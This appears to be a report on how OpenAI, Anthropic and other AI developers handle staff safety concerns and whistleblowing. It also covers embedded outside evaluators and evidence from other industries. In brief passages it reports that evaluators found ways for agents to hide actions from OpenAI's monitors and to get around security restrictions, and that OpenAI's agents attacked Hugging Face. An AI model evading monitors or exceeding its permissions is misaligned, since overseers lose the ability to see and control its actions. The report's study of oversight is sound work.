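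OpenAI has a lighter process for safety concerns than for misconduct. It prefers staff to settle safety concerns through ordinary discussion, but they can go to Compliance or the hotline at any time. Compliance then consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, it can close the matter. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and its two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

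An employee may not know which process her concern belongs in. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. Someone who discovers that colleagues skipped a test usually can't tell whether they did so intentionally. Since breaking a published framework now violates California law, she would probably do better to report the skipped test as misconduct and ask for an investigation.

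The lighter process would have done little for the two employees whose e-mails about monitoring were set aside by executives. Compliance could have closed the matter after finding that the right executives had heard the concern and decided to go ahead. That is a sensible way to handle most disagreements, but it doesn't help when the employee's complaint is that those executives are taking too much risk.

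OpenAI's list of misconduct also includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the use of unapproved communication channels. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 had broken clear rules. But the policy doesn't mention Signal or explain how staff may talk to an outside evaluator the company has invited.

Callers to OpenAI's Integrity Line can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through it. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. In a small team, however, the complaint itself might identify the caller, for example if only four people saw the test result it describes. OpenAI's policy also lets staff go to Congress, a regulator or the California Attorney General without telling the company first. It does not give them the same freedom to approach an independent safety organisation, which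 signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter requested in 2024.

### What the other developers publish

Anthropic published one of its whistleblowing policies in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes it and comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that advises insiders. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The company keeps its rules on other misconduct private. Employees and directors can use the published policy, and apparently research partners can too.

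Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. A report about him goes to the president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the board, but she is also a founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If an employee accused the company's leaders of agreeing to ignore the policy, neither recipient would be independent of the accused.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked xAI in July 2025 why its policy was private, the company answered that the policy applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since people considering a job there might want to read it. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to answer, and did so again under its new name, Z.ai, in the institute's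 November survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, so American securities law requires their boards' audit committees to accept anonymous staff complaints about accounting. An engineer worried about a model's behaviour couldn't rely on that procedure.

| Company | Who receives a safety report | Anonymous? | Does it reach the board? | Are use and outcomes public? |
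|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance team | Yes | If Compliance escalates it | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if it concerns him | Yes | The president is a director; the 2024 scaling policy also had the officer update the board on substantial breaches | Some information, informally, through a METR review |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not published | Not published | Not published | No |

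California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel whether or not they publish anything about it, so a blank in the table doesn't mean that a company has no channel.

### How outsiders have graded the policies

AIWI grades transparency in levels. A company reaches the first by publishing its policy and the second by also publishing how many reports it receives and what happens to them. No AI company had reached the second level by December 2025. Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting system and submit it to internal and external reviews, but this promise doesn't commit it to publishing the results.

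The levels measure only what a company discloses. To assess the quality of OpenAI's channel, AIWI used Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the European directive. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led work on the international standard for such systems. The reviewers made 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it considered critical.

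OpenAI's policy still has important gaps. AIWI found no right of appeal, no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of the legal department and executives, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy also omits the monthly updates to whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. AIWI assessed only the written policy, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its policy.

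AIWI gave OpenAI slightly too much credit for its deadlines, counting the two-day and 30-day targets among the policy's main improvements without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct. Because other developers had not published their policies, AIWI thought their systems were unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. That may be right, but an unpublished policy could still be good.

### Where insiders can get advice

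AIWI, led by Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, connects insiders with lawyers who work for free and offers grants for legal defence. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The service would suit someone who has seen something odd in a test and can describe it in general terms. It is much less useful to someone worried about a secret model design, because the question would reveal the secret.

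AIWI advises people to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern inside the company. The National Whistleblower Center goes further and tells insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers must serve the company. Its leader, Stephen Kohn, represents people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

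Two figures that AIWI cites seem to support this advice. Whistleblowers had reported internally first in 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases that the agency documented. If both figures described the same population, whistleblowers who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not (95/75 compared with 5/25).

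But the figures come from different groups. If 95% of all whistleblowers report inside the company first, including the many who never win an SEC award, the difference disappears. Employers also can't punish whistleblowers they don't know about. The figures are a good reason to see a lawyer first, but they are little help in estimating how dangerous a particular hotline is.

Insiders can also report outside the company to the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and opened a reporting tool in November 2025. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted system. The office's staff don't answer to the developer, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models with fines since August 2026. The office does not appear to have published how many reports it has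 received. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but would not have the European protection against dismissal.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access its staff have. Their job is to assess safety, not to receive complaints, but employees can tell them about concerns without breaking a confidentiality agreement if the company permits the conversation.

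The terms for outside evaluators changed considerably in 2026. METR's (2026) June post on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks to attack its system for monitoring internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the computers it lent them stayed in the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

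The evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The exercise began on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and covered the monitoring system as it was up to that date. The findings are the best independent support so far for the two employees who had worried about monitoring, although it is still unclear which weaknesses the employees had in mind.

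OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions on their own. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed code that would help attackers or findings that would embarrass the company.

Anthropic had announced better terms a week earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access*, six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without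 revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee can therefore raise a concern informally with someone who is allowed to investigate it and publish the result. This gives some official approval to conversations like those OpenAI's directors had in hallways.

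These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier will have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the agreement, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. METR does not seem to need the work financially, however, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

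The developers' worry about leaks is also reasonable. The same month, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-level access to several developers would be an attractive target.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November fall well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Their limits on Slack access and staff conversations also affect informal disclosure. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to raise a concern without her managers knowing would therefore have to go elsewhere.

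Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (in a report republished by WXPR) that conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The four projects are narrow, and thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Apollo has six people and four months to test whether models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential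 evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions.

### Research from other industries

Nobody appears to have measured whether reporting channels reduce AI risks, so the best evidence comes from ordinary companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

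Financial rewards seemed to matter. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities after speaking up.

The study is good evidence that insiders notice things that official watchdogs miss. But it covers only exposed frauds that led to legal claims. A reckless but lawful decision at an AI company would not appear in such a sample, and no American programme pays people to report one.

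The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases. Of these, 43% were detected through tips, about three times as many as through internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied just over half of the tips. The examiners chose which cases to describe, so the sample is not random.

More importantly, the employer is usually the victim in these cases. A company that learns from its hotline that a purchasing manager is stealing has a financial reason to stop him. But if an employee reports that a model needs three more months of testing, acting on the report will cost the company money. Statistics about theft therefore probably overstate how well a hotline would work for AI safety.

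For a 2020 paper, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied how much companies use their internal channels, drawing on more than a million reports from NAVEX, the hotline company whose software Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. An increase of one standard deviation in staff reporting, a large but not exceptional difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the following three years.

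The link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits suggests that managers should worry if their hotline gets no reports. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, since a dangerous model doesn't lead to one until it hurts someone. Still, the link is a good argument for AIWI's second level of transparency. If OpenAI and Anthropic published the number of safety reports they receive each year, outsiders could at least see whether anyone uses the channels.

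### What AI company staff think of the channels

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust their whistleblowing policies." This is plausible, especially at companies that treat the policy as confidential. But AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, and the people most willing to answer a whistleblower organisation's questions are probably those with a concern or a bad experience, so its statement can't be used to estimate how common distrust is.

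There appears to be no published survey of a random sample of staff at a frontier developer. Such a survey would be difficult to run without the company's help, and employees might not trust one that their employer had arranged. An evaluator with a company laptop and access to the staff directory could run one more credibly, if the terms of their access allowed it.

Even a good survey might not show how many employees would actually report a concern. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined the results from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total. They found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people intended to blow the whistle than to whether they did. If 80% of a developer's researchers said they would report a skipped safety test, the proportion who actually did might be much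 lower.

In the meta-analysis, workplace characteristics also appeared to predict retaliation better than the whistleblower's characteristics did. But the studies it combined were about wrongdoing and predate frontier AI companies, so they give no direct evidence about researchers who hold valuable equity and may be worried about conduct that is legal.

### Whether better channels would replace informal disclosure

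Companies want staff to use official channels instead of talking to friends and reporters, and they have a fair case. An official report leaves a record and reaches someone whose job is to check it. It also avoids leaking secrets unrelated to the concern. If OpenAI had run a trusted hotline in 2022, the employee who asked a director in a hallway about the GPT-4 test in India might have used it instead, and the board might have received a full account.

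Whether a company's hotline works depends on who answers it. At OpenAI, an investigator now discusses the findings of a misconduct inquiry with human resources, then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". This works if the accused is an engineer, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, has no manager except the board, and the policy doesn't specify how a complaint about him reaches it. A company could fix this by sending such reports straight to an outside director who has their own lawyer. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever would have found that useful in 2023, though they might still have feared that Altman would find out.

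The person who made the dinner-party remark about the Startup Fund was apparently not trying to report anything, so they would not have used a hotline. Directors can learn some information of this kind by talking to staff regularly without executives present. Such conversations are informal but hardly secret.

Lawful risks are even harder for company channels to handle, because even an honest and independent Compliance team can establish only who made a decision and what they knew. It can't settle whether the public should accept the risk, and the public can't form a view on a risk it never hears about. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that a developer under voluntary rules "shares only what it wants and hides the rest." Koch has an interest here because he runs AIWI, but he can point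 out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced the attack.

Embedded evaluators could do more than a hotline about risks that break no law, provided they can talk freely to staff and publish their conclusions. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this. An Anthropic researcher who thinks a launch is reckless but legal can tell METR, and Anthropic can't suppress METR's assessment. But the researcher can't explain to METR a concern about the model's architecture. Model architecture was the subject Mikita Balesni and his colleagues were arguing about at OpenAI before they lost their jobs.
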